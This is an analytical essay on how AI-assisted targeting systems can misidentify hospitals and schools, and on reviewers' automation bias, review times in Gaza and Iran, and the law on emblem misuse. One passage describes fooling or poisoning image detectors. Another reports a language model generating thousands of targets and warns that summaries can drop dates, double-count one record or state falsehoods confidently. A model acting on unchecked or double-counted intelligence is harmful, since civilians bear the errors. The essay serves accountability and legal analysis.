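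The method fails where a building's use leaves no visible trace, as with a clinic in the basement of a block of flats. An image of a playground shows that children used the place when the image was taken, but not whether troops have moved in since. Activity can also mislead. Just Security points out that aid groups often travel in convoys of armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds and use a lot of radio equipment, all of which can resemble a military unit. In Kabul in August 2021, a US drone killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after observers mistook the water containers in the aid worker's car for explosives.

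### What a missing emblem shows

Medical sites are protected even without an emblem, and some have practical reasons not to show one. Chatham House notes that armies sometimes leave front-line medical posts unmarked because a large red cross would give away the camouflaged troops nearby. In some recent conflicts, medical organisations have also chosen not to mark their buildings, a reasonable choice if they expect the emblem to attract fire. Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross told Swissinfo that people may have had the same fear when the emblem was introduced in 1864, and that it proved wrong. His argument is fair over the long run, but it is little help to medical staff whose enemy is already bombing hospitals.

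Failing to detect an emblem is weak evidence that a building is not a hospital. Suppose that half of all hospitals display an emblem that the sensor could pick up, and that the detector finds 80 per cent of those. It then finds no emblem on 60 per cent of hospitals. If one in ten of the buildings under review is a hospital, finding no emblem on a building lowers the chance that it is a hospital from 10 per cent to about 6. With a thermal camera and emblems in ordinary paint, the detector would find none, and the chance would stay at 10 per cent. Even the drop to 6 per cent is not evidence that the building is a military target, since most of the other buildings could be homes and shops.

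### Damage, obscuring and manipulated images

Smoke, dust, snow or rubble can cover an emblem, and a blast can bring down the roof it was on. Detectors trained on intact buildings may not recognise a damaged school where people are sheltering. Such failures matter most after a first strike, when there may still be time to cancel the next one.

People can also deceive a detector on purpose. They can alter an image, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, or tamper with the training data so that the detector learns errors. Either method could make a protected site look like a target or a target look protected (faked emblems raise separate legal questions). Hinck and colleagues suggest training a model against a second one that produces manipulated images. This makes the model more resistant to the kinds of manipulation used in training, but cannot guarantee that it will resist new ones.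 Devitt and colleagues would also require developers to protect their training images and labels from tampering and to avoid building on models from unverified sources.

### Lights, radio and radar signals

A site can also send out a signal, so that nobody has to interpret a picture. The current rules are in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996), which prints the version in force since 1994. It reserves its signals for medical units and transports, so an ordinary school or a food convoy cannot use them:

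- *Lights.* Medical aircraft may show a blue light that flashes 60 to 100 times a minute, and no other aircraft may use it. Medical vehicles should have one too, but police cars and others may also use blue lights unless the warring parties agree otherwise.
- *Radio.* A medical transport's broadcast of its position and route must be in English and follow a standard urgency signal.
- *Radar.* Medical ships and vehicles, as well as aircraft, may carry a transponder, which answers a radar pulse with a code.
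- *Sound.* Hospital ships can identify themselves to submarines by sending the letters YYY and their call sign in Morse code under water.

In Cauderay's trials, observers could identify a helicopter's blue light from up to 10 km at night but only 1.5 km by day, far less than the three nautical miles (about 5.6 km) that international guidance recommends. Sweden rejected the revised rule on lights, partly because its experts found that blue glass domes could shatter in the cold air at high altitude.

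### A protective emblem across several frequencies

Hinck and colleagues, who work at German military institutions, first proposed a more ambitious system in 2023. They want an emblem that many kinds of sensor can detect, so that a weapon could recognise a protected site by itself. For a fixed site such as a hospital, it would work as follows:

1. The hospital continuously transmits a radar signal with its position and an identifying code.
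2. An approaching weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out its own position relative to the hospital.
3. The weapon queries a database to confirm that a protected site is on record there and that the code is genuine.
4. It sends a radio signal to an electronic tag at the hospital.
5. The tag replies, and the weapon breaks off the attack and steers away.

Hinck and colleagues estimate that the radar signal could give up to 30 seconds' notice before a missile arrives. That might be enough time to divert the missile, but hardly enough to evacuate a ward. The exchange with the tag would come even later, because the longest range for a tag in their 2023 version is about 2 km, which a missile flying at 250 m per second covers in eight seconds.

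The system also depends on a database, so a clinic missing from it would fail the third step, just as it would fail a no-strike check. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that the connection to the database may be unavailable, and suggest that a person could then decide. But a person far away would also need a connection, and jamming could cut both. An enemy could also jam the hospital's own signal. The proposal does not settle what a weapon should do when it receives a hospital's signal but cannot confirm it. The presumption of civilian status suggests breaking off the attack, but that would also protect anyone who copied the signal, which is why authentication matters so much to digital emblems.

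Other weaknesses are political. Every state would have to fit its new weapons with receivers and retrofit or retire the old ones, and Hinck and colleagues doubt that all governments and manufacturers would comply. A force could also switch the function off and blame a software fault.

Moving units are the hardest case, because a database cannot hold a fixed position for them and a strong transmitter would reveal their position to the enemy. For ambulances, Hinck and colleagues suggest tags that work only at short range. For people on foot, they suggest tagging weapons instead, so that an attacking system would treat anyone without a tagged weapon as protected. Medics and civilians would not need to carry tags, but a fighter could gain the same protection by removing the tag from a rifle.

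## Combining sources, and what human reviewers catch

A school detector scores one picture at a time. Data fusion combines that score with other evidence, such as a database entry, an intercepted call or an informant's tip, and can produce a wrong result with high confidence even when every sensor has worked correctly. Human reviewers are meant to catch such mistakes, and recent experiments give some idea of how often they would.

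### From separate reports to one score

No public document explains how Maven weighs its sources against each other. The textbook method uses Bayes' rule for updating a probability, and has five steps:

1. *Common format.* The software converts each report into the same fields, such as position, time, type of object and source.
2. *Matching.* It decides which reports concern the same object, mainly from how close they are in place and time.
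3. *Weighing.* It gives each report a factor, which is how much likelier that report would be if the building were military than if it were civilian. A factor of 5 favours "military", a factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor below 1 favours "civilian".
4. *Score.* It multiplies the starting odds by all the factors and converts the result into a probability.
5. *Threshold.* Buildings above a set probability appear to the user as possible targets, and the rest drop out of view.

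With starting odds O₀ and factors f₁, f₂ and f₃, the score is:

O = O₀ × f₁ × f₂ × f₃, and P = O / (1 + O)

Suppose the odds that a building is military start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. Three reports then arrive, and each multiplies the odds by 5. The odds rise to ¼ × 5 × 5 × 5 = 31.25, a probability of 97 per cent.

The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make errors in the others more likely. If all three copy one old record, they count as a single piece of evidence. The odds are then ¼ × 5 = 1.25, and the probability is 56 per cent. With a threshold of 90 per cent, treating the reports as independent would wrongly make the building a recommended target.

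Reports that copy the same source may look independent because they can have different formats, dates and issuing offices. This is why the databases that listed the Chinese embassy's old address in Belgrade seemed to confirm one another. Software can correct for copying only if each report records where its information first came from.

An analyst's opinion can also repeat an existing record without adding independent evidence. Someone who reads "naval facility" in a record may then see one in an image and file a confirmation. That confirmation should get a factor close to 1, but a system would probably treat it as fresh imagery analysis. The repeated looks at the Minab school may have had this effect, but nobody has reported whether Maven counted the school's record more than once.

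The amount of old data the software had to work with is better documented. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who appeared in a Sky documentary. According to the analyst, internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but updates ran far behind, and staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. If that is right, any system fusing this data had to work with many old records.

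### Other errors in fusion

Matching can attach a report to the wrong building. A radio intercept located to within 100 m could have come from anywhere in an area of about three hectares, which in a town could include dozens of buildings. Software that assigns the intercept to the nearest building may attribute a command post's radio traffic to a clinic across the street. In the documented cases, such as the Kabul warehouses and the Kunduz hospital, people made the errors rather than software.

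A location offset causes a similar error, but repetition makes the result look more reliable. If a satellite's images all sit 30 m too far east on the map, each detection of a military lorry in a barracks yard may land on the school next door. Ten images will then agree on the same wrong location, and a fusion program that treats them as independent will assign that location a higher confidence score with each pass.

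Missing data can also be mistaken for evidence that no civilians are present. Suppose a drone would see civilians on 30 per cent of daytime passes over a school, but on only 5 per cent over a military building. Each pass that shows none then multiplies the odds that the building is military by 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36. Ten such passes multiply the odds by about 21, which takes the building in the earlier example from 20 to 84 per cent. But if all ten passes took place at night, when a school is empty, the correct factor is 1 and the probability should still be 20 per cent. People make this mistake without software. Pentagon records that The New York Times published in 2021 include strikes approved after short or obstructed video had shown no civilians. The claim that fusion software would repeat the mistake is an inference.

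Dates and warnings about uncertainty tend to get lost when data moves between systems. If the receiving system has no field for "position estimated from house numbers", it will store the position without that warning. The Belgrade reviewers also lacked this warning. A system might also date an imported record from the day of import, making a ten-year-old entry look new. No public account describes this dating error in a targeting system, but it would defeat any check based on a record's age.

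The last error is to weigh protected status against other evidence. Suppose a fourth report correctly identifies the building as a school, and the software divides the odds by 10. If it has counted the old record three times, the odds fall from 31.25 to 3.1, and the building still scores 76 per cent. If it had counted the record once, the score would be 11 per cent. It is not publicly known whether any fielded system works like this. A fixed rule for protected status would avoid the problem, because other evidence could not override it.

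### Language models that summarise intelligence

Maven users can also ask language models questions instead of reading the underlying reports. Woodcock and Dorsey write that the platform has included Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. They cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets within 96 hours and that Grok generated 2,000 of them. It is unclear what "generated" means here. Grok may have picked buildings out of raw intelligence, or it may have turned analysts' finished files into a list, and these uses pose very different risks.

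No public description explains how these models handle the source, age or reliability of what they summarise, so the dangers have to be inferred from how summaries work. A summary leaves things out, and can easily lose a date or a "possibly". It could also turn two documents based on the same record into "several sources indicate", double-counting that record. Language models also sometimes state false information confidently, and Woodcock and Dorsey object that developers optimise them for fluent text rather than for checking facts.

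Fluency might also make readers less critical. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes this as plausible but found no study that tested it directly. There is some evidence that experts accept language models' mistakes. A randomised trial described in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found significant automation bias among physicians who used a language model for diagnosis, even when the model was wrong.

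The same tools could help reviewers, though. A language model with access to every file on a site could point out where an analyst's stray remark contradicts the official code. A person would struggle to find a remark like the 2019 one about the Minab school among thousands of notes, but a model could find it in seconds, provided someone had connected the model to the tool that held it.

### How readily people follow wrong advice

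The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which reviewers reject good output in favour of their own judgement. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives an example of algorithm aversion. When the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

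In the largest experiment on a military task, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; journal version 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

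People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. It was about 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI leads to overconfidence in it. Some of the changes were corrections, so the rates do not measure error.

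In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials counted, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the testing covered the case at hand, but a system could pass extensive tests on tanks and still be poor at recognising schools.

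Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues take as evidence that aversion is the more common fault. This figure may be too high, because some of the "rejections" may be cases in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. Kahn and colleagues describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent, but their 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

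Another study found aversion in people closer to real targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The team found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

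The Israeli result shows whose information people trust, but it doesn't test whether they would notice a hospital on the target list. A reviewer who is wary of software in general can still approve a particular mistake. The gap in trust between human and machine sources disappeared when participants received more detail about the intelligence. This is encouraging if the details are independent, but if they all copy one record, showing them could make a 56 per cent case seem like a 97 per cent one.

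Two smaller experiments found the opposite. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants briefly saw eight aerial images, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its symbol and had to say which it had carried. A robot then gave a random second opinion. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67 per cent in the second (423 people), and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent and from 65 to 41 per cent respectively. They were somewhat less willing to reverse an answer of "civilians" than one of "enemies", which is the safer direction.

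Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short video clips of a person approaching friendly troops with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had AI-style labels, which could be correct or incorrect, and the labels made no statistically significant difference. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and a sample of 81 could miss a moderate effect.

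The most likely explanation for the difference is that the Australian cadets could see the rifle or camera on the screen, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's assessment. A reviewer who receives a fused score without the underlying images and reports is in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

### Experts, haste and fatigue

Seeing the evidence does not always protect even trained people from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

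| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades with a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Judging from above whether a walled compound is a school or a barracks takes interpretation, as grading a mammogram does. The Minab image was probably closer to a mammogram than to a clip of someone holding a rifle. These rates do not carry over directly, though, because no force would knowingly field a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. More accurate systems may not solve the problem, because people seem to check less when a machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

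*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some reassurance. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. Many of the studies that found bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. But an officer with hundreds of targets to approve by morning may also have reason to hurry.

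Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested the effect of haste directly. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer from a simulated recognition system that was right 92 per cent of the time. Seeing it raised their accuracy from 65 to 79 per cent, still well below the system's own accuracy. They overruled some correct answers and accepted some wrong ones.

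Participants relied on the system more when they had seen the faces for two seconds than for ten. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced their accuracy by 44 per cent after two seconds and by 31 per cent after ten. That difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment does not establish whether haste makes people miss more machine errors. Participants missed many of the errors even after the longer view.

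Tiredness may make reviewers more confident in their mistakes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 experiment on detecting undersea threats, found that automatic cues did not improve detection when participants were alert. Fatigue made participants more confident when they reported threats that were not there. The equivalent mistake in targeting would be confidently identifying a civilian building as military.

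Kahn and colleagues could test only errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For protected sites, errors of omission may be more dangerous. A reviewer who expected Maven to flag outdated records, as some users did, could easily assume that no alert meant the software had checked the record and found no problem.

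### Review time in Gaza and Iran

The best-known figure for review time comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. According to a summary in Responsible Statecraft, *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, the military used the system to select more than 30,000 targets with minimal human input, ignored a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, and struck many of the suspects at home. If one in ten of those marked was innocent, the homes of more than 3,000 innocent people could become targets. *Black Box Warfare*, quoted on Schneier on Security, gives a figure of more than 37,000 targets and repeats reports that many operators approved the system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

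The Israeli military describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, according to Sharma in the Journal of Defence Studies. The legal journal JUSTICE explains that, under the military's stated principle, only a commander can make the final decision to use force. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* adds that military lawyers must approve every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. Tal Mimran, a legal expert who has taken part in such reviews, told SIGNAL Media that after a system locates a target, a team weighs the intelligence, the risks, the military gain and the legality.

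Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way Lavender was used to the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the problem was the confidence threshold, and slower reviewers might have approved many of the same targets. The two accounts may also describe different stages. The reported twenty seconds could be the time taken to confirm one entry on a list, with a legal review later. A signature on every target does not show how long the signer spent reviewing it, and the military has not published review times that would settle the question.

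Review times for Iran are not public either. Five thousand targets in 96 hours is one every 69 seconds, but that is the rate for the whole force, and the number of reviewers is unknown. Fifty reviewers working in parallel without breaks would each have had nearly an hour per target, while five would have had less than six minutes. Woodcock and Dorsey also mention a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Reviewing each of those for ten minutes would take 167 people working without a pause.

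### What happens to the time saved

The case for machine support is that it relieves people of routine work. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that, ideally, users could leave technical details to the system and spend more time on larger choices, such as compliance with the law of war. This is plausible if collecting data once took nearly all of analysts' time, as Cukor estimated.

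Woodcock and Dorsey reply that slow steps in the process give people time to verify and doubt, and that without them reviewers just approve what the software proposes. Shereshevsky, who found no automation bias, still worries about the number of targets. A human-led process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. Forces that once spared many lawful targets because they lacked capacity could then attack far more of them. Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not as an experimental finding.

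Both sides could be right, depending on what a force does with the time. Suppose ten people work eight hours each, which gives 4,800 minutes. Preparing a target takes 40 minutes by hand and 4 with software, and they use the rest of the time for checking:

| Plan | Targets per day | Checking time per target |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100 | 8 minutes |
| Software, same number of targets | 100 | 44 minutes |
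| Software, same checking time | 400 | 8 minutes |
| Software, ten times the targets | 1,000 | 48 seconds |

Even the third plan, in which everyone checks at least as carefully as before, sends four times as many wrong records to reviewers if the error rate stays the same. The Army's exercises with Maven and the campaign in Iran suggest that the US military has so far used much of the gain to reduce staff and increase the number of targets.

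Extra time also helps only if reviewers can see what the software left out. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes workflows in which AI determines which options reach a commander, so that the commander sees only one highlighted building on a screen. A reviewer with 44 minutes and only a score of 97 per cent has little to examine. If the same reviewer could open the three reports and see where each came from, a few minutes might be enough to find that they all came from one old record.

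## False use of emblems, and sites that lose protection

Most of the errors reviewers have to catch are unintentional, such as an outdated record or a misread image. But fighters can also abuse protection deliberately, for instance by carrying ammunition in an ambulance or running a command post from a hospital basement. Each proven case gives attackers a reason to doubt the next red cross they see, and so does a false accusation they believe.

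### Three separate rules

Article 38 of Additional Protocol I forbids improper use of the red cross and the other protective emblems. A commander who paints a red cross on a supply lorry breaks this rule even if nobody is deceived or hurt.

Article 37 forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming protection under the law of war. The attacker must invite the enemy's trust and intend to betray it. Pretending to be a civilian counts as a false claim of protection, even without an emblem. Under Article 85, perfidious use of an emblem is a grave breach, and so a war crime, if it is wilful and causes death or serious injury.

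A different rule, in the Geneva Conventions and Article 13 of the Protocol, covers real hospitals and ambulances, which can lose their special protection if they are used for harmful acts. The attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit whenever appropriate. In the usual example of an exception, a patrol under heavy fire from a hospital's windows may shoot back at once.

| | Main treaty basis | What has to happen |
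|---|---|---|
| Improper use of an emblem | Protocol I, Article 38 | Someone uses the sign without being entitled to, or for a forbidden purpose |
| Perfidy | Protocol I, Article 37 | Someone kills, injures or captures an enemy by betraying trust in legal protection |
| Loss of special protection | Geneva Conventions; Protocol I, Article 13 | Someone uses a real medical site for harmful acts and ignores a warning |

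One act can fall under more than one rule. ICRC's *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals* (2025) points out that military use of a hospital that displays a red cross may also be improper use of the emblem, and may amount to perfidy. The distinction between false use of an emblem and loss of protection still matters to an attacker, who must give a warning before attacking a real ambulance that carries ammunition, but not before attacking an army lorry with a false red cross, because the lorry never had special protection. The two may look identical from the air. If the attacker cannot tell them apart, the presumption of civilian status favours treating the vehicle as an ambulance.

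### Colombia, 2008

On 2 July 2008, Colombian military intelligence officers posed as an international aid group and persuaded guerrillas of the FARC, a leftist rebel army, to put 15 hostages on the officers' helicopter. The hostages included the former presidential candidate Ingrid Betancourt. Two weeks later, CNN reported on photographs that showed a team member wearing a bib with the Red Cross symbol and part of the organisation's French name. The ICRC's *Colombia, Misuse of the Emblem* reprints the report.

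President Álvaro Uribe admitted the misuse and apologised, but called it one man's mistake. He said the officer had put the bib on in fear when the helicopter was about to land among so many guerrillas. But CNN's military source said the photographs were taken before take-off, and a video that became public on 4 August supported this. According to Human Rights Watch (2008), the video showed the soldier wearing the bib before the operation started, while the team took photographs beside the helicopter.

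The Red Cross then said that the misuse appeared deliberate (Swissinfo's *ICRC “deplores” improper use of emblem*). Uribe's government conceded that the whole truth had not come out in its first investigation. It announced a new inquiry and reversed its decision to decorate the team, Inter Press Service reported.

The emblem was clearly used improperly, since Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, also forbids such use. Mark Ellis of the International Bar Association told CNN that it could be a war crime. That seems doubtful, because nobody was killed, and the grave breach in Article 85 requires death or serious injury and applies to wars between states. It is harder to say whether this was perfidy. The team overpowered two guerrillas on board, and Article 37 prohibits capture by perfidy, but the United States does not accept that customary law does.

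Expatica pointed out that the FARC had previously agreed to hand hostages over to Red Cross staff, so the trick could have made later releases harder. But the FARC released six hostages to a Red Cross mission the following February, so trust had survived, at least between parties who dealt with each other directly. A drone operator looking at an unknown ambulance has no such relationship to rely on.

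### The raid on Ibn Sina hospital, 2024

On 30 January 2024, about 12 armed Israelis entered Ibn Sina hospital in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank. They wore civilian clothes, and several had dressed as medical staff. They killed Mohammed Jalamneh, a Hamas commander, and two brothers from Islamic Jihad, Mohammed and Basel al-Ghazzawi. Basel was partly paralysed and was receiving treatment there.

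The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights (2024) and two other rights groups accused Israel of extrajudicial killing, perfidy and an unlawful attack on a medical facility. The Intercept (2024) also concluded that the raid had probably broken the law on perfidy. Radio Free's repost of the article, *Here Are the Laws Plausibly Broken by Israel in Its Raid* (2024), quotes the legal scholar Aurel Sari, who considers it perfidious to pose as medical staff or civilians in such an attack. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, but Sari notes that the Israeli Supreme Court accepts customary law as binding. He does not think the hospital's own protection was at issue, because the operation targeted the three men, not the building.

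The Israeli military replied that Jalamneh was about to carry out an attack and was using the hospital as a hiding place. It did not explain how the three men died. Michael Schmitt, in the Lieber Institute's *The Ibn Sina Hospital Raid and International Humanitarian Law* (2024), thinks it premature to call the raid perfidious, for two reasons. The first is that the team kept carrying a wheelchair after revealing its weapons, which suggests it may have wanted to take Jalamneh alive. Schmitt agrees with the United States that customary law allows capture by such deception. His second reason is that the team drew its weapons inside the hospital, so by the time it reached the third floor nobody could have mistaken it for medical staff.

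Schmitt admits that the wheelchair argument is speculation. The point about the weapons is stronger but incomplete, since the disguise may already have got the team into the hospital. The hospital's medical director said the men were shot in their sleep. If so, the disguise did not deceive the victims, which complicates the charge of perfidy. But the killing of Basel al-Ghazzawi would then be harder to defend, because the law forbids attacking people whose wounds have left them unable to fight.

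No account describes a red cross or red crescent on the team's clothing. Schmitt notes that the rules on emblems do not forbid medical clothing as such, so Article 38 may not apply to the raid. The raid could still make fighters suspicious of people in medical clothes.

### What an attacker must establish about a hospital

Lawyers and armies often treat the loss of special protection as permission to attack. Jourdan (2026), in *When loss of protection does not permit attack*, argues that this is a mistake. A hospital also has the general protection of a civilian object, and an attacker has to show that both have ended. Together with the ordinary rules on attacks, this gives five conditions:

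1. Someone is currently using the hospital for acts harmful to the enemy that fall outside its humanitarian duties.
2. The attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the acts have continued.
3. The use contributes effectively to military action, and an attack would bring a definite military advantage.
4. The attack is confined to the part of the hospital that someone is misusing.
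5. The attacker takes all feasible precautions, and the expected harm to patients, staff and other civilians is not excessive.

The treaties list some things that do not count as harmful acts. Staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, sentries may guard the building, and weapons taken from wounded fighters may still be inside. A photograph of a rifle in a ward is therefore weak evidence by itself of a harmful act.

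The third condition is the contested one. A 2016 Red Cross commentary says it is hard to imagine a harmful act that would not also turn the hospital into a military objective. Jourdan gives the example of a remote clinic that hides an armed group's outdated radios. The clinic may lose its special protection, which would allow the enemy to search it and seize the radios, but bombing it would bring no military advantage.

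According to Jourdan, an ambulance may lose its special protection if a force parks it next to a gun battery to deter an attack, but it still does not become a target, because it adds nothing to the battery's firepower. If the force instead moves the battery next to a hospital, Jourdan thinks the hospital keeps even its special protection, since nobody has used the hospital itself for anything. The force would still be violating its own duty to protect the hospital. The view that the hospital keeps its special protection is Jourdan's own reading of the treaties, but it makes sense, because the hospital's staff cannot move the building or the guns.

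### Accusations in Gaza and Ukraine

*Attacks on hospitals during the escalation of hostilities in Gaza* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), documented 136 strikes on at least 27 hospitals and 12 other medical facilities between October 2023 and June 2024. Israel said that Palestinian armed groups were using all but two of the hospitals it attacked.

Israel gave the most detail about Al-Shifa, the largest hospital. In the four weeks from 27 October 2023, its military issued more than 27 statements on the hospital, which it described as Hamas's main headquarters. It cited intercepted calls, sources in the health system and interrogations, and published animations of extensive tunnels under the buildings. It also says it gave a specific warning in November. OHCHR could not verify the claims, and found that two videos released in January 2024 showed much more limited tunnels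 than the animations had.

A declassified US intelligence assessment, reported by Newsday (2024), supported part of the Israeli case. US intelligence agencies were confident that Hamas and Islamic Jihad had used the Al-Shifa complex and sites beneath it to house command infrastructure, store some weapons and hold at least a few hostages. They did not fully support the claim that the hospital was the central node of the groups' activities, and they believed that Hamas members had left days before Israeli troops entered on 15 November. On this evidence, armed groups probably misused the hospital, but on a smaller scale than Israel alleged, and at least some of the misuse may have stopped before the raid.

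Israel rejects the UN's assessment. Its mission in Geneva said that the hospitals report relied on information from Hamas health authorities, and that it was Hamas that used hospitals for terror (BBC's *UN says Israeli attacks pushing Gaza healthcare towards total collapse*). When OHCHR made similar criticisms in an earlier report, the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs called its conclusions absurd in view of the evidence (*Israel Rejects OHCHR's Update Report*, 2024).

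Such claims can be hard to judge even for people working inside a hospital, as happened at Nasser hospital in southern Gaza. MSF suspended its non-critical work there on 20 January after its staff saw masked armed men, arbitrary arrests of patients and a suspected movement of weapons (MSF, 2026). The hospital replied that the armed men were civilian police there to protect patients and staff, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). MSF resumed its work in April, after the authorities had restricted the entry of weapons and armed people. MSF also said it had never witnessed hospitals in Gaza being used as command centres.

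On 12 November 2026, an Israeli airstrike hit Nasser's surgical wing and killed six people, including a surgeon and a 13-year-old boy. *An Israeli strike on a hospital highlights the devastation to Gaza's healthcare* (Chehayeb, 2026) reports that the Israeli military said, without giving evidence, that it had targeted a Hamas commander who used the hospital as a base. MSF's observations from January can't serve as that evidence, because they describe different people ten months earlier and the law requires the misuse to be current.

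After bombing Maternity Hospital No. 3 in Mariupol on 9 March 2022, Russia similarly claimed that members of Ukraine's Azov battalion were in the building. Its defence ministry then denied any air strike and called the event staged, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Photographs showed rescuers carrying out a wounded pregnant woman. Experts appointed through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found that Russia had given no effective warning, so the attack would have been unlawful even if Azov members had been inside.

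### How false use erodes trust

A simple model shows how a few cheats can damage the emblem for everyone. Let p be the share of vehicles that are medical, a the share of medical vehicles that show an emblem, and f the share of other vehicles that show one falsely. The probability that a marked vehicle really is medical is:

P(protected | emblem) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

"Protected" here refers only to the special protection of medical vehicles. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured f in a real war.

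Suppose an area has 10,000 vehicles, of which 500 are medical, and 450 of those carry an emblem. If 1 per cent of the other 9,500 vehicles carry a false emblem, there are 95 false emblems, and 83 per cent of the marked vehicles are medical. If 5 per cent carry one, there are 475 false emblems, and 49 per cent of the marked vehicles are medical.

A little cheating does so much damage because medical vehicles are rare. If they made up only 1 per cent of the traffic, a false-marking rate of 1 per cent would bring the figure down to 48 per cent. Distrust can also make the emblem less reliable. If ambulance crews decided that the emblem no longer helped them and only half kept it on, the 49 per cent in the first example would drop to 34. A digital emblem is meant to provide authentication, which would reduce f.

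### Why the number does not permit an attack

If 49 per cent of marked vehicles are medical, the other 51 per cent are not necessarily lawful targets. Some drivers may have painted a red cross on a food lorry or a family car out of fear, and those vehicles are still civilian objects. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,500 non-medical vehicles are military, and 5 per cent of military and civilian vehicles alike carry a false emblem. Then 100 of the 925 marked vehicles, or about 11 per cent, are military.

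The law also requires the attacker to assess the particular vehicle in front of them. The average rate of misuse across all marked vehicles can justify a closer look, such as a search at a checkpoint, but it does not resolve doubt about this vehicle, which must be presumed civilian while that doubt remains. If the vehicle is a real ambulance that someone is misusing, the attacker must still give a warning. Even if it is a military target, patients may be inside or civilians nearby, so the rules on proportionality and precautions still apply.

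Attackers are poorly placed to estimate f because they benefit from a high figure. The ICRC's *Attacks on the medical mission identification of issues and good practices* (2026) observes that some warring parties may misuse hospitals to hide military activities, while others often claim opportunistically that a hospital has lost its protection. A system that counted every accusation as misuse would overestimate f and give real emblems too little weight.

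### Would automatic deference invite abuse?

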